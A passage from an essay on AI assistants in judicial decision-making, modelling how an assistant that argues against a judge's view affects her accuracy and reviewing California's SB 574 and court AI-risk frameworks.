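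An assistant that helped the judge assess each item separately could work better, because it might lower the feedback strength itself. Halving the feedback strength from 0.5 to 0.25, with no opposing argument, also gives a leaning of 0.067, but the ratings move by only 0.017. So in this model, questions about how well the customer could see would be more useful than a general speech for the defence. Whether real people respond this way is unknown.

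An assistant that argues against the judge's first view can also talk her out of correct decisions. Suppose her first view is correct in 900 of 1,000 cases and the assistant argues against it in all 1,000. If it talks her out of 45 of her 100 mistakes (45%) and 45 of her 900 correct decisions (5%), she is right as often as before. To avoid making her less accurate overall, its arguments would have to change her mind at least nine times as often when she was wrong as when she was right.

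The models in the conversation experiments by Jones and colleagues fell far short of that. When participants got feedback, a model arguing for the right answer persuaded them about three times as often as one arguing for the wrong answer, and less often when they didn't. A judge who has studied a file should resist bad arguments better than people solving puzzles, but perhaps not well enough to make constant opposition worthwhile. Opposition would help more in close cases, where her first view is less likely to be right.

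AI arguments for both answers had a similar trade-off in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. They helped people on questions the AI got wrong, but not overall. Neither experiment measured how people rated evidence.

An assistant that always argues the other side can reduce the danger of false doubt by telling the judge so. She should then weigh only its arguments, because the fact that it disagrees is not evidence of who is right. She might find that easier to remember if the assistant said "here is what the defence could say about the light" instead of "I think you may be wrong". But she might also dismiss the assistant because she knows it would object to anything.

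Trials already have opposing lawyers, and a judge has usually heard both sides before she forms a settled view. The assistant may have an advantage over the lawyers because it can respond to the particular step in her reasoning that has changed. If her rating of the identification has gone from 5 to 8, it can ask what she has learned about the customer's eyesight since she gave the first rating. Opposing lawyers can't normally see those ratings, so they have to guess which of her views to answer.

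### What court rules cover

California's governor approved SB 574 on September 30, 2026. The law forbids arbitrators, who decide disputes privately outside the courts, from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, 2026). Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to it, and must take reasonable steps to verify its output and disclose its use in documents they submit to a court.

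The ban on delegating decisions does not apply to judges, although the R Street Institute describes the bill as if it did. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), an earlier version would have required judges to disclose whether they or anyone helping them had relied on generative AI to research or draft a decision. The legislature removed that requirement. The final law instead directs the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, to revisit its Standard 10.80 in light of developments in generative AI. Rule of Court 10.430 requires state courts to set policies on how judges and staff use AI, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574*.

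SB 574 deals mainly with bad output and doesn't address how anyone should weigh evidence after using an assistant. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, refers to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on AI errors. Checking for such errors is necessary, but it can't show whether a judge has come to overrate the customer's identification.

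A ban on delegation has the same gap. An arbitrator who reads an AI summary, revises her ratings of the witnesses and then decides for herself has arguably not delegated anything. Her decision could still differ from the one she would have made if she had read the file instead.

The National Center for State Courts, which advises American state courts, sorts uses of AI by risk. In the R Street Institute's summary of the framework, drafting opinions is a moderate risk that calls for checking accuracy, pretrial risk assessment is a high risk that calls for human review and a human decision, and courts should not automate decisions about incarceration at all. This order makes sense if the main danger is a machine taking over the decision, but drafting may pose a greater risk of coherence shifts than risk assessment does. A draft can contain pages of reasons for believing one witness over another,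 while a risk score does not assess the evidence of guilt.

SB 574's most useful provision for this problem may be one that applies only to arbitrators. It bars them from relying on AI-generated information outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. If judges had to give parties the same notice and chance to comment on AI summaries, Parry's lawyer could point out, before the judge had settled on a view, that the summary left out the dusk. As written, though, the rule might not cover such a summary even in arbitration, because everything in it could have come from the record.
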